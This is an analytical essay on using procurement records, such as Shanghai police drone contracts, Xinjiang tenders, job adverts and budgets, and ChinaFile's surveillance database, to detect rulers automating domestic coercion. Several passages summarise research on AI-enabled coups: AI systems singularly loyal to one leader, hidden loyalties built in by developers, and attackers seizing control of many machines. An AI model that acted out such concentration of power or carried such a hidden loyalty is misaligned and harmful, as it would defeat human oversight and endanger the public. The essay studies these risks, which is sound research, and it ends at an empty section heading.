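# Public procurement records as an indicator of automating domestic coercion

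## What procurement records contain and why they might show a ruler replacing police

Public procurement is the buying of goods, works and services by state bodies. Governments spend an estimated US$13 trillion a year through contracts, according to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Open Contracting Data Standard*, which documents a common format for publishing contract data. Police forces, border guards and riot units make some of their purchases under the same rules as schools and hospitals, and where those rules require publication, there are public documents about cameras, drones, robots and software. Researchers have used these documents to study how states control their own populations, chiefly in China, where tenders from Xinjiang became the model case.

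Procurement records might also help show whether a ruler is replacing police with machines. States have always needed coercive personnel, such as police, guards and soldiers, to use force at home, and these people can refuse an order, leak it or change sides. If a ruler bought machines in order to need fewer of them, outsiders might see the purchase orders before the machines appeared. It is less clear whether anyone could recognize such an order, because a police force that only wants cheaper patrols will buy much the same equipment.

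### From budget line to delivery

*The Open Contracting Data Standard*, from the Open Contracting Partnership, divides a purchase into planning, tender, award, contract and implementation. A single identifier can join the records of one purchase across all these stages, according to the partnership's *How does the OCDS work?*. Chinese agencies use their own numbers, but the sequence is similar. Two orders for police drones in Shanghai illustrate it. One district's order shows the early stages well, and a larger order from the city's police headquarters shows the later ones.

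At the planning stage, an outsider sees little more than a budget line listing an agency, a heading and a sum. The police of Yangpu district in Shanghai (上海市公安局杨浦分局, 2026) printed a budget number on the cover of their tender file for a drone policing system. That number links the order to 3.2 million yuan of planned spending.

The next record is the procurement notice, a public announcement that a state body wants to buy something, or has changed, cancelled or awarded a purchase. The Yangpu police's notice invited open bids by 10 a.m. on 1 June 2026, with a ceiling price of 3.136 million yuan. Such a notice shows who the buyer is, what it wants to buy, the most it will pay and the timetable.

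The tender document, the detailed file attached to a notice, usually describes the equipment itself. The Yangpu police asked for three linked pieces of software. One manages drones that the district shares with the city police, and passes their live video, images and positions to the police video network. Another stores that material and searches it with AI algorithms. The third gives other government departments basic flight control and routine inspection, with recognition of pedestrians and vehicles. The industry heading in such a file can mislead a search. The police of Chongming district rented drones for up to 1.25 million yuan under "leasing and business services", so a search under aircraft or security equipment would miss the contract (上海市公安局崇明分局, 2026).

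When a portal publishes bids, they can include details of individual items. *投标分项报价一览表* (2026) is the itemized price table from a bid in Henan province by 中移系统集成有限公司, a systems-integration company. It lists one police drone management platform for 300,000 yuan, to be installed within 30 days of signature, and describes the platform's functions panel by panel.

An award notice, which names the winning supplier and usually the price, can contain far less detail. *PackBot 525 Robotic System for Chief of Special Operations Bureau* (2025), a notice in New York's official gazette, The City Record, records that the city's police bought a robot for $389,940 in August 2025. The City Record's second PackBot notice (December 2025) lists the same model for the same bureau, from a different supplier, at $420,586. Neither notice states what the robot is for or whether the second was an addition or a replacement.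 British notices sometimes state a purpose. *DJI M4TD drones* (2026), a notice on the United Kingdom's procurement portal, Find Tender, records that Cambridgeshire police bought two drones for a training team at £13,335.32 before tax. However, a purpose stated at the time of sale does not bind whoever flies the drones later.

The contract adds obligations and dates. The city police headquarters bought a year of drone flights for 13,227,567 yuan under 上海市公安局's *警用无人机飞行服务的合同* (2026), a "contract for police drone flight services". An outside auditor reviews the price after acceptance and can lower it but not raise it, so police spending totals based on contracts like this are upper limits. The parties signed electronically on 16 June 2026, eleven weeks after the service term began on 1 April. Either the flights started without a signed contract or there were none in the first weeks of the term,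 so the signing date is a poor guide to when the flights began. The main text names the municipal bureau as buyer, and only a supplementary clause near the end says that the police aviation corps will carry out the contract. That detail matters to anyone trying to learn whether a machine went to a use-of-force unit, one whose members arrest, disperse, guard or shoot.

Delivery is the hardest stage to see in procurement records. The Shanghai bureau agreed to inspect the service on written notice from the supplier, but the agreement doesn't prove that an inspection took place. Payment is also weak evidence of delivery, because the bureau owes the last instalment by the end of October 2026, five months before the flights are due to stop.

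The public does not learn at any stage which crowds or streets the drones will film, on whose orders, or why the police wanted them. The contract leaves the list of services to an annex, which the published file names alongside a confidentiality agreement but does not include. The platform that the Henan bidder offered shows who created each flight task, for which unit and for what planned time, and it logs the flight, but these records stay inside the police network.

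### The dependence argument

Rulers depend on people who can refuse orders, and machines may remove that dependence. Rulers have to buy those machines, and purchases leave records, so procurement records could show a ruler replacing police. Each of these four claims is open to doubt.

The best supported of these claims is that people with guns can refuse orders, and one well-documented case comes from the Chinese army. On 18 May 1989, superiors in the Beijing Military Region ordered Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, to send 15,000 troops and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into the capital to enforce martial law against protesters. In the court record published by Human Rights in China as *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), Xu recalls objecting that good people and bad, soldiers and civilians, would be mixed together, and telling his superiors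 that those who had appointed him could also dismiss him. Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) carries another English transcript and dates the trial to 17 March 1990. *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014) had already reported the refusal more than a decade before these transcripts were published. Xu went to prison for five years, according to *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen's protesters*, an article on the leaked video of the trial.

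His case also shows that one refusal may achieve little. Under pressure from his superiors, Xu telephoned the order to his army's political commissar, and he told the court that he had not obstructed the unit. The crackdown went ahead without him and became a massacre, as The New York Times recalls in *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025). The military prosecutor claimed that Xu had seriously interfered with the deployment, and read out leaflets from the square that called him a hero of democracy, but a prosecutor asking for a severe sentence had reason to exaggerate the damage. A ruler probably has less to fear from a single general than from the chance that others will copy him.

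Three works build on this dependence but differ on what could end it. In a 2016 post on the political-science blog Duck of Minerva, Heather Roff, a scholar of autonomous weapons, started from the work of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. They argue that leaders survive by keeping a "winning coalition" of supporters satisfied, usually by giving them goods. Roff wrote that if a leader could link autonomous weapons to systems that track people's movements, faces and online activity, repression would be cheap and reliable, and the leader could intimidate the coalition instead of rewarding it.

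Roff considered the objection that leaders need large bureaucracies, whose members want something in return for their support. She granted that this has held so far. But she argued that every earlier system of repression relied on human enforcers, who are corruptible and fickle, so history contains no test of a system without them. In her view, a ruler who no longer needs people to commit the violence need not worry about their discontent. Her argument is a good reason to doubt that the past settles the matter, but it gives less support to the claim that tax collectors, engineers and clerks would also lose their leverage over the ruler. Roff also expected the outcome to vary with a regime's type, resources and technical capacity.

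A reader's comment below her post describes a more modest version, which procurement records are more likely to show. Remote-controlled riot robots would still need operators, but there could be fewer of them, and they could be unarmed, work in a few buildings and be closely supervised through digital records. A small number of armed loyalists could then keep the operators obedient. This would not require machines that make their own decisions about force. The task logs on the Henan platform are a small, ordinary example of such digital supervision, whatever the police there want them for.

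*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve human interests partly because they cannot run without human labour, including that of the security forces. It describes two ways these forces restrain a government. They can overthrow it, or stand aside while others do, if it antagonizes them too much or badly harms the part of the population they come from. They can also refuse particular orders, either as whole organizations or one person at a time. Automation weakens both restraints. According to the paper, this can happen without anyone plotting it, since states may automate to keep up with rivals or to run a cheaper administration. But the paper also lists control among the attractions of automation, because officials can build power bases of their own and act on their convictions in ways that a successfully controlled machine would not.

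Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar are more concerned with a deliberate seizure of power. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), they note that even dictators rely on others, and warn of AI systems "singularly loyal" to one person or a small group. They think a coup could succeed without the whole army changing over to such systems, because a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could stop the rest from intervening. Their scenarios assume AI far more capable than anything available at the time.

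The same authors give reasons to doubt that a machine frees its owner from dependence at all. A developer could build in a hidden loyalty to someone else, and an attacker could take control of many machines at once. A ruler who replaces officers with robots may find that the supplier now has the power to refuse. The Shanghai bureau's contract touches on this risk in what reads like a standard clause, which bars the supplier from using, without permission, software or hardware that could automatically stop or obstruct the system.

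Procurement records might reveal some of a ruler's purchases but miss other ways of getting the machines. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine a head of state who abuses procurement procedures to assemble a personal guard, which is the kind of purchase an outside reader would hope to catch. They also imagine advanced AI designing and making weapons with hardly any people involved, and factories for general-purpose robots switching to military ones. Roff mentioned black markets. A software update might also make a machine the police already own more autonomous, with no new order for hardware.

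The last step may be the weakest, because an absence of notices is very weak evidence that nothing was bought. The Open Contracting Partnership itself warns that contracting information is often unavailable to the public, and a presentation on the data standard, hosted by Development Asia (2022), adds that publication often covers only one stage of a purchase.

### Two motives and three kinds of machine

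Loyalty-replacing automation means buying machines so that a ruler needs fewer people who could refuse, leak or defect. Routine modernization means buying similar machines for cost, safety, staffing or performance, without changing human control of force. A false positive is a routine modernization purchase misread as loyalty-replacing automation. The two kinds of purchase differ in purpose, which the records leave out, so the evidence has to come from patterns across many purchases and from what happens to staff. Kulveit and colleagues complicate this distinction, because if automation makes a ruler less dependent on people whatever the reason for it, a long run of innocent purchases could have the same result as a deliberate plan.

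A machine can raise or lower the need for staff, depending on whether it complements their work or substitutes for it. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the difference with the pocket calculator, which took over arithmetic but still needed someone who understood when to apply it, whereas AI might do both jobs. Drones can be complements because they can require human pilots. In a 2025 contract (上海市公安局, *合同通用条款及专用条款*), the Shanghai police agreed to pay 3,258,150 yuan for drone pilots working eight hours a day, five days a week, for about seven months. The pilots come from a private company, though, so the purchase may still shift work away from officers. The contract includes no police headcount that would show whether it does.

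The machines differ in autonomy, meaning how much they sense, decide and act without a person approving each step. For the dependence argument, it helps to distinguish systems that watch, machines that patrol under supervision, and machines that can apply force without a person approving each act.

Surveillance systems are common in the records. Under 上海市公安局's *电子警察设备建设及更新费用项目（包件一）的合同* (2026), the Shanghai police ordered new and replacement traffic cameras at 164 junctions and stretches of road for 11,196,000 yuan. The Chinese term for this equipment translates literally as "electronic police", so a careless keyword search could misclassify the cameras as robots that do police work. The cameras can't arrest anyone, and they may even create work for officers, who have to follow up what the cameras find. Surveillance can still reduce a ruler's dependence on police if, as Kulveit and colleagues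 fear, it lets the state break up unrest early, before large numbers of troops have to be ordered to face a crowd.

A drone or robot on supervised patrol does part of an officer's job, but a person still flies it, watches the feed or decides what to do next, and that person can refuse. The important changes are in how many such people there are, where they work and who employs them, so the remote operators the commenter mentions matter more here than the drone's range.

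A machine that can use force without a person approving each act would come closest to what Roff described, because no officer would be in a position to refuse. None of the orders above is for such a machine, and the word "autonomous" in a specification is not enough to identify one. In Find Tender's *Supply of a Quadruped Robot* (2025), London's policing authority set out requirements for a four-legged robot with "manual and autonomous arm functionality", but the arm is for handling objects. The authority also wanted to be able to attach other manufacturers' equipment, and an order for the robot would not show what the police might add later.

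## Xinjiang: what tenders, job notices and budgets showed from 2016 to 2018

Xinjiang, in north-west China, is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who make up a little under half of the region's population. In July 2009 riots broke out in the regional capital, Urumqi, and local forces could not stop them. Uyghur militants carried out attacks in several Chinese cities in 2013 and 2014. The authorities hired more police, and the build-up accelerated after Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party secretary in August 2016. Xinjiang does not publish the size of its police force, but local offices had to advertise to hire, build and buy. Two academics, Adrian Zenz in Germany and James Leibold in Australia, used those advertisements to track the build-up.

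### Counting police from job adverts

The regional government began putting its civil and public service vacancies online in 2006. The adverts give the number and type of posts and the requirements for residence, ethnicity and education. Zenz and Leibold (2017), in *Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State*, collected them from hundreds of regional websites and sorted the security posts into three tiers. Regular officers and the heavily armed special police units, who hold secure civil service jobs, form the top tier. The middle tier staffs small police sub-stations in neighbourhoods and villages. Assistant police, mostly on contracts, form the bottom tier and in theory have no enforcement powers of their own. The tiers matter to the dependence argument because a ruler probably has more to fear from a mutiny of special police than from a walkout of unarmed assistants.

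Their September 2017 follow-up in China Brief, *Chen Quanguo*, explains how they avoided counting a job twice. They compared the identification numbers that many posts carry and left out notices that re-advertised unfilled posts. They also ignored adverts for fewer than 50 posts, partly to allow for unfilled vacancies. The table gives their yearly counts of security posts, first from the March 2017 article and then from a later joint paper, which Zenz (2018) excerpted in testimony to the US House of Representatives.

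| Period | Posts advertised, 2017 article | Posts advertised, later paper |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2008 | 6,876 | 8,647 |
| 2009–2011 | 15,841 | 17,352 |
| 2012 | 11,559 | 12,030 |
| 2014 | over 10,000 | – |
| 2015 | 9,314 | – |
| 2016 | 31,687 | – |

The March article has no separate figure for 2013. The later counts are slightly higher, perhaps because Zenz and Leibold had by then added the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organization with its own police.

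The increase under Chen is so large that such differences hardly matter. China Brief reported 90,866 posts for August 2016 to July 2017. The later paper reported 100,680 for Chen's first twelve months, compared with 64,505 for the decade before. Assistant police made up 95 percent of the posts in China Brief's count and 86 percent in the later paper's.

The 90,866 posts are easily confused with the nearly 90,000 extra officers that Zenz and Leibold wrote about in March 2017, before the authorities had advertised most of those posts. They wrote that the response to the 2009 riots had brought in these officers and raised spending on public security by 356 percent. Their source was a Foreign Affairs article of 23 December 2016, so the officer and spending figures both cover July 2009 to some point in 2016. The adverts they collected for 2009 to 2016, excluding 2013, add up to at least 78,000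 posts, so 90,000 is plausible as a count of vacancies. It may be too high for officers, because by their estimate the authorities fill only 80 to 90 percent of advertised posts. The Foreign Affairs article's claim that police vacancies in 2016 exceeded the total for 2008 to 2012 by 30,000 can't be right, because there were only 31,687 security vacancies of any kind in 2016.

To turn vacancies into a headcount, Zenz and Leibold started from an estimated 21,480 police in 2007. They added 75 percent of the policing posts advertised from 2008 to August 2017 and subtracted 3 percent a year for retirement, death and other losses. This gave 112,886 police, or 478 per 100,000 people, compared with their estimate of 212 for China as a whole.

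The estimate's weak point is its assumption that 75 percent of posts were filled. In a sample of twelve assistant police intakes from 2017, the authorities filled 63 percent of posts on average, and some intakes for new police stations reached only 38 to 41 percent. Applying 63 percent to Chen's first year would remove about 12,000 people and leave Xinjiang with roughly 430 police per 100,000 residents, still twice the national estimate. The national estimate also looks too high, since its total of 2.625 million police is about 190 per 100,000 for a population of some 1.39 billion. The Uyghur Human Rights Project (2023) adds that the Xinjiang figure leaves out the centrally commanded People's Armed Police, the forces of the Production and Construction Corps, and the local government departments that help the police. The estimate is rough, but these errors are too small to remove the gap between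 Xinjiang and the country as a whole, and several of them make the gap look smaller than it was.

### Where the money went

Budgets provided a check on the job adverts. Spending on domestic security in Xinjiang rose from 5.45 billion yuan in 2007 to 30.05 billion in 2016 and 57.95 billion in 2017, according to *China's Domestic Security Spending*, which Zenz published in China Brief in March 2018. The category includes courts, prosecutors and the People's Armed Police as well as ordinary policing.

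The 356 percent rise does not fit this series, which grew by about 450 percent between 2007 and 2016. It may cover only the regional government's own spending, without that of its prefectures and counties. Cui (2010), in *Xinjiang security funding increased by 90 percent*, reported for the state newspaper China Daily that the regional government planned to raise public security spending from 1.54 billion yuan in 2009 to 2.89 billion in 2010. A 356 percent rise from 1.54 billion would bring spending to about 7 billion, far below the 30 billion that Xinjiang spent in 2016. Zenz and Leibold give neither a base year nor an end year, so the percentage is of little use.

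A dispute over national figures involved the same confusion between levels of government. In February 2018 the state broadcaster CGTN criticized an unnamed Western report for its "vague estimate" that China had spent US$26 billion on domestic security in 2016. Zenz replied that the full figure was US$175 billion, and that published accounts usually cite only central government spending, about a fifth of the total.

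He also addressed the objection that Xinjiang was only catching up after years of thin policing. The objection has some merit, and Zenz and Leibold had partly accepted it. They estimated that before 2009 the region had fewer police per head than the rest of China. But its security spending per head was double the average of China's provinces and regions from 2014 to 2016 and more than triple in 2017. If the region were only catching up, its spending growth should have slowed once it passed the average.

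In November 2018 Zenz broke the 2017 increase down by budget line. China Brief's *Xinjiang's Re-Education and Securitization Campaign* attributes most of it to a few categories, including detention centres, the justice system and two vague lines headed "other". CNN (2018) reported growth of 239 percent for managing detention centres, 118 percent for the justice system and 351 percent for "other domestic security expenditure". Zenz checked the departmental accounts of 18 counties with large Muslim populations to find out what "other" meant. Construction and other capital spending made up about 70 percent of both "other" lines. He did not choose the counties at random, so the percentage may not hold for the whole region.

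The budget line that consists mainly of police wages and benefits contributed little to the increase, even though hiring reached a record that year. This was partly because assistants were paid little. Their average pay in 2017 was about 4,700 yuan a month, so 60,000 of them would cost roughly 3.4 billion yuan a year, about an eighth of the 27.9 billion by which security spending grew. Some will also have been paid for only part of the year. A reader who had only the budget might have concluded that Xinjiang was spending on buildings and equipment instead of people, when it was hiring on a scale that Zenz and Leibold thought unprecedented in China.

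### What the counties bought

The French news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) reviewed Xinjiang's security tenders in June 2018. Its report, *Chinese firms cash in on Xinjiang's growing police state* (Dooley, 2018), found companies competing for thousands of tenders that local governments had published since the beginning of 2017. The governments wanted police uniforms, armoured cars, cameras and whole re-education centres, where the authorities held people without trial and made them attend classes in Marxism.

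Dooley, citing Zenz, put Xinjiang's security spending in 2017 at more than 58 billion yuan. The South China Morning Post ran the AFP report as *China’s hi-tech police state in fractious Xinjiang a boon for security firms*, converted the sum to US$8.8 billion and called it "surveillance spending" in the summary under the headline. That label is wrong because the 58 billion yuan is the whole domestic security budget, including judges' salaries.

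The contracts give a better idea of how much equipment there was. Hikvision, the world's largest supplier of surveillance equipment, won at least five security contracts in Xinjiang in 2017, worth 1.85 billion yuan in total. Dooley took these figures from Its114, an industry website with government ties. Dahua Technology, another Chinese company, won one contract worth 4.3 billion yuan in Yarkand county.

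One of Hikvision's five contracts, worth 309 million yuan, was for Moyu, a poor rural county of 530,000 people. AFP obtained a tender that described about 35,000 cameras, or one for every 15 inhabitants. They were to cover schools, streets, offices and 967 mosques, where the authorities wanted to ensure that imams kept to a "unified" script. The winning company would also supply six video monitoring systems for the county's re-education centres. The county justified the project by describing its religious atmosphere as "thick" and social resistance as "relatively complex".

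Moyu could not afford the system. In the first ten months of 2017 it spent over a billion yuan on public security, more than three times its total revenue. AFP's report says this spending "almost quadrupled" from the previous year, but also gives the growth as 380 percent, which would be nearly fivefold. Private investment covered around 85 percent of the Hikvision deal, and the county promised an annual return of 8 percent, which it hoped to pay with traffic fines from the new cameras. Xinjiang signed at least 14.9 billion yuan of such partnerships for security projects in 2017, over twelve times the 2016 figure. These deals can give police cameras years before the full cost appears in a public budget, which is one of several reasons to treat security budgets with caution.

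A signed contract did not guarantee a working system either. By June 2018 Yarkand's project with Dahua was on hold. Hikvision told AFP that the Moyu project was "continuing", but would say no more because the project was "secret".

Purchases also helped Zenz and Leibold with their count of police. Many of the new assistants were to work in "convenience police stations", small street-corner posts that ran round-the-clock patrols and offered phone charging and umbrellas. In March 2017 Zenz and Leibold wrote that Xinjiang was building tens of thousands of these stations. By September they had found a news report about an order of heating and cooling equipment for 7,300 of them, and they lowered their estimate to 7,500. Their September article misstated the density as 323 stations per 100,000 people. For a region of 23.2 million people, 7,500 stations come to 323 per million.

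### Checking the tenders for re-education centres

The re-education centres are the best test of how far tenders can be trusted, because much other evidence about them came out later. The Chinese government at first denied that they existed. Zenz (2018), in a paper for Central Asian Survey, recounts that its consul general in Kazakhstan said in February 2018 that "we do not have such an idea in China", and that in May the foreign ministry said it had "not heard" of the matter. The paper drew on official sources, including construction and procurement bids. China Brief had published a short version, *New Evidence for China’s Political Re-Education Campaign in Xinjiang* (Zenz, 2018), in May 2018, and its editors later noted that Zenz corrected the longer paper that September.

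The official account changed in August 2018, when the Chinese official Hu Lianhe told a United Nations committee that people guilty of minor offences went to "vocational education and employment training centers". He again denied that there were re-education camps. From then on, the dispute was mainly about what the buildings were for.

Zenz replied with the budgets and tenders. Vocational spending in Xinjiang fell by 7 percent in 2017, the year construction of the centres began in earnest. Nine of the counties he sampled spent 106.8 million yuan on vocational education, only 4.7 million of it on construction. Police bureaus had issued most of the tenders he found for the centres, and justice bureaus a smaller share. China Brief also cites Xinjiang's amended ordinance of October 2018, in which the "vocational skills training centers" appear as "re-education institutions". These records are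 good evidence of who built and ran the centres but weaker evidence of what happened inside, since a police budget could also pay for training.

Leaked documents gave more detail about the inside of the centres. In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the China Cables, which included a classified telegram on how to run the centres. Zenz read it as instructions for running them like prisons. The Chinese government called the leaked papers "pure fabrication and fake news". Its London embassy said that there were no detention camps and that the vocational centres had been set up to prevent terrorism after thousands of incidents since the 1990s.

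*The Xinjiang Police Files* (Zenz, 2022) describes a larger leak of tens of thousands of files hacked from police computers in two counties. They included instructions for special police with military assault weapons to guard the centres. Zenz compared photographs and internal documents with satellite images and construction bids to confirm where the facilities stood. Reporters from more than a dozen media outlets did their own checks, including on locations. Moyu (Karakax in Uyghur), the county that wanted video systems for its re-education centres, also kept a spreadsheet, leaked separately, that gives the reasons for interning 311 people and for releasing them or not.

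There are two reasons for caution. First, as Zenz concedes, a forger could use published tenders to make a fake leak look consistent. He answers that only the Chinese government could have produced material on this scale, with its portraits of police officers and pictures from inside police stations. That is convincing for the Police Files, but less so for the Karakax spreadsheet, which has no date, author or stamp. Second, much of the evidence passed through Zenz. He lists eight publications of internal or semi-internal material from Xinjiang and names himself as a publisher of six. This makes work that did not depend on him more valuable, such as AFP's reporting in Moyu, where one-fifth of the adults in one village had been sent to the centres.

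Tenders could not show how many people the state was holding. Spreadsheets in the Police Files indicate that 12.3 to 12.7 percent of ethnic minority adults in one county were in some form of detention in 2018. ChinaFile's *Public Security Minister's Speech Describes Xi Jinping's Direction of Mass Detentions* uses a leaked speech from June 2018 to support earlier estimates that one to two million people were detained across Xinjiang. Even internal figures may be too low. In *Xinjiang's Repression of Uyghurs Has Evolved, Not Ended*, a 2026 Foreign Policy article, former Xinjiang police officer Zhang Yabo says that county officials hid the true numbers from their superiors. He also says that the security forces received orders in early 2020 to destroy every file on the camps.

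The tenders proved to be good evidence that the centres existed, and of who was building them and how securely. Outsiders will find this research harder to repeat now that Xinjiang notices are missing from the national procurement portal.

### Cameras and recruits together

Xinjiang bought machines and hired people at the same time, which matters to anyone looking for signs that a ruler is replacing police. Investment in information technology and communications there rose from 5.1 billion yuan in 2013 to 10.1 billion in 2014 and 13.6 billion in 2016, and was due to reach 24 billion in 2017, according to Zenz and Leibold. In 2014 the authorities advertised for video surveillance staff for the first time, and in 2015 they advertised for people to monitor the internet.

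Urumqi had 46,953 cameras in November 2009, according to the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC). By 2016 it had over 160,000, and 1,000 people watched them around the clock. The city had also split its neighbourhoods into 6,281 zones, with an estimated 86,000 officers, assistants and volunteers to patrol and manage them.

The technology created much of the new work. A camera or a database could pick somebody out, but a person had to stop them, check their identity card and look through their phone. Human Rights Watch (2019) analysed a mobile app that connected police and other officials to the region's central data system. In a separate essay, Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that the authorities regularly sent a million government employees to stay in Muslim homes and report signs of religious feeling. The Intercept (2021) found reports from neighbourhood informants,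 as well as text messages and phone records, in a leaked Urumqi police database. Zenz and Leibold thought that surveillance still relied on large numbers of unarmed staff to watch screens, patrol and scan phones, and that Chinese officials overstated what digital policing could do when they boasted of coverage without "blind spots".

Many of the recruits belonged to the groups under surveillance. In three recruitment drives in Kashgar prefecture in 2015 and 2016, 83.2 percent of the people hired were Uyghurs. The sample is small and not representative, but visitors and local informants also reported many minority recruits in the south.

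This recruitment is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the dependence argument. Kulveit and colleagues expect security forces to restrain a government that badly harms the population they come from. A ruler who took that danger seriously would be unlikely to recruit tens of thousands of extra people, especially from the population he is repressing, unless he had other ways to control them. Chen's administration had several. Assistant police jobs paid well for people without a degree, and part of the pay depended on performance. An academic who visited in 2018 saw Uyghur officers on patrol without firearms, while better-armed and better-trained police ranked above them. Several sources also told Zenz and Leibold that minority officers who tried to resign were threatened with detention, and one assistant policeman described such a threat on a legal advice website. These controls gave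 staff strong reasons not to refuse orders and were cheaper than building robots.

None of this proves that cameras and police labour are complements in the strict sense, because Chen's campaign could have driven both purchases and hiring without either causing the other. The video surveillance jobs are the clearest case of equipment creating work, but they were a small part of the total. Cameras may also have saved labour in each place they covered. If Urumqi's 1,000 watchers worked in three equal shifts, each watcher on duty was responsible for about 480 cameras, and no police force could post guards in that many places. Without the cameras, Xinjiang might have hired even more people or watched fewer places, and the records don't show which.

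### Did the machines replace people later?

Mass hiring could also have been a temporary stage. A government might need many people to install a system, collect data and frighten the population, but far fewer once the system is running. In that case, police numbers should fall after 2018 while the equipment stays in use.

Nobody outside the government seems to have the figures to check this. In December 2023 the Uyghur Human Rights Project was still relying on the headcount estimate for 2017. Job adverts alone would not be enough, because they measure new hiring. Once the authorities had staffed 7,500 police stations, vacancies would fall sharply even if every officer stayed in the job.

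The limited later evidence suggests that people remained important. *The architecture of repression* (Xu, Leibold and Impiombato, 2021) still included police sub-stations in its account of grassroots control. Ma Xingrui, who succeeded Chen in December 2021, ended the most visible police tactics, according to *Xinjiang’s Repression of Uyghurs Has Evolved, Not Ended*. But Zhang, who worked as a village police officer from late 2016 to 2023, describes work that still required many staff. In 2023 local officials went through ten years of residents' records to meet quotas for short-term detention, and repeatedly visited the homes of people who refused work assignments. Guards watched one mosque in his area 24 hours a day. *Escaped Policeman from China Provides an Inside Look at the Police State* (Giesen, Obermaier and colleagues, 2026) also reported on Zhang, but he is one witness from one part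 of Xinjiang and could not have known how many police the region employed.

A fall in police numbers could also reflect a shortage of recruits rather than doubts about officers' loyalty. Xinjiang was already struggling to fill police vacancies in 2017, and Zhang saw his village lose so many working-age adults to detention and labour transfers that mostly the old, the sick and children remained. A police force that cannot find recruits has reason to buy machines even if it trusts its officers.

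## Counting tenders across China, and the notices that are missing

Xinjiang was an extreme case. To see what the whole country was buying, ChinaFile, the Asia Society's online magazine, collected some 76,000 notices for surveillance equipment and services. Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg analysed them in *State of Surveillance* (2020), relying on documents and conversations with experts because reporting inside China had become so difficult. Their count is probably too high in some respects and too low in others, and these errors matter to anyone using such records as a warning sign.

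### How ChinaFile chose its notices

Batke and Ohlberg searched the national procurement portal with two lists of keywords. The first covered surveillance equipment, such as "facial recognition camera", and surveillance programmes, such as Project Sharp Eyes, a campaign begun in 2015 to cover all "key public spaces" with video by 2020. The second covered buyers whose job includes watching the public, such as police bureaus, the Communist Party's political and legal commissions, and the offices that receive citizens' petitions. According to ChinaFile's account of the method, a notice had to match both lists, and the buyer's keyword had to appear in the field for the purchaser's name. The search would therefore exclude a police order for office chairs or a school's order for cameras.

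The search produced 76,375 notices, posted between 29 June 2004 and 19 May 2020. Of these, 22,061 were award notices. About 7,000 had attachments, and only several hundred explained at length why the buyer wanted the equipment.

Some of the notices found in the main search are irrelevant. One search term, *ping'an*, is part of the Chinese name of Safe Cities, a surveillance programme, but it also means "peaceful" and appears in many place names. Batke and Ohlberg kept it in the main search to avoid missing relevant notices, and replaced it with longer phrases when they calculated local spending.

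The search's keywords concern the surveillance of public spaces, so it would find an order for a riot robot only if the notice also contained one of those terms. Finding orders for robots requires a separate search. A matching notice also doesn't show how much of the technology the buyer wanted. In 2019, Chongxin county in Gansu province sought nearly 400 cameras but explicitly wanted facial recognition for only five of them, three at the bus station and two at a temple that attracts tourists.

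### What the counts showed

The number of surveillance notices grew by nearly 1,900 percent from 2010 to 2019, according to ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*. Purchases may have grown more slowly if local offices started to post more of what they bought. Some keywords also refer to programmes that did not exist in 2010, which biases the comparison towards later years.

ChinaFile found from award notices that authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of all counties in China, bought surveillance equipment in 2019. This figure is more reliable than a count of notices because duplicates don't inflate it, so any error from missing notices would only make it too low.

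The spending total is much less complete. Awards from 2016 to 2020 that mentioned Sharp Eyes came to more than 14 billion yuan. Xinjiang's security partnerships with private investors came to about as much in 2017 alone. Those partnerships included construction, but the comparison still suggests that the awards capture only part of what China spent on surveillance.

ChinaFile also found that local surveillance systems were poorly connected. More than 8,500 state and Party bodies appeared as buyers in the roughly 22,000 awards, an average of fewer than three each. They bought their systems separately, and no single database held all the country's surveillance data, so even a sophisticated tracking system might lose a person who crossed a county line. Officials knew this and were trying to fix it. In 2019, for example, Beijing wanted a platform that could combine video from some 200,000 cameras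 belonging to different departments, with capacity for a million.

Experts disagreed about how reassuring the gaps were. Samantha Hoffman of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute warned against dismissing the systems as chaos, because projects that take decades can be effective before they are complete. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch raised a doubt that matters more for procurement research. She told ChinaFile that her organization had documented purchases of equipment for combining police data, but knew much less about whether the police had managed to combine it.

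Because there are so many buyers, the purchases are hard to read as one ruler's plan. Raoyang county in Hebei province spent more than 191 million yuan on surveillance, apparently to stop a gang that was stealing oil and gas. But Beijing set the general direction through successive national campaigns, so a sudden rise in orders across many counties may reflect a deadline from above and need not mean that officials feared unrest or doubted their police.

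About a tenth of the buyers were Communist Party organizations, which installed surveillance equipment under their own control instead of leaving all monitoring to the police. A Party office with its own cameras may be able to check what the police tell it. Leaders could then depend less on the police for information, though they would still need police to make arrests.

Attachments to the notices sometimes give a reason for a purchase. Xiqiao, a town in Guangdong province, wanted 300 facial recognition cameras and hoped for a "breakthrough in addressing the difficult problem of how to control people". But companies that act as middlemen post the notices and create many of the attachments, and local governments in different places used identical sentences about people who "assemble illegally". Such language may come from a consultant or a national policy document, so it is weak evidence of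 local officials' own worries.

ChinaFile later shared a larger collection with The New York Times. *Four Takeaways From a Times Investigation Into China's Expanding Surveillance State* (Qian, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) reports on more than a year's analysis of over 100,000 bidding documents. The reporters found police using phone trackers in all 31 of mainland China's provinces and regions. At least 25 had built databases of men's DNA, which can also identify a man's relatives in the male line. In one bidding document, the Ministry of Public Security said the country's video systems still lacked analytical capabilities and listed the failure to centralize data among the biggest problems.

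The Times study confirms the breadth of the purchases, but it is not an independent check on what is missing, because ChinaFile collected the documents for both. The reporters did follow up on one plan, in which police in Fuzhou wanted a facial recognition camera in the lobby of a Days Inn hotel. The front desk manager told them that the camera there could not recognize faces and did not send video to the police network. The manager may not have known everything about the camera, or the police may never have got what they wanted.

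### Software and the people who run it

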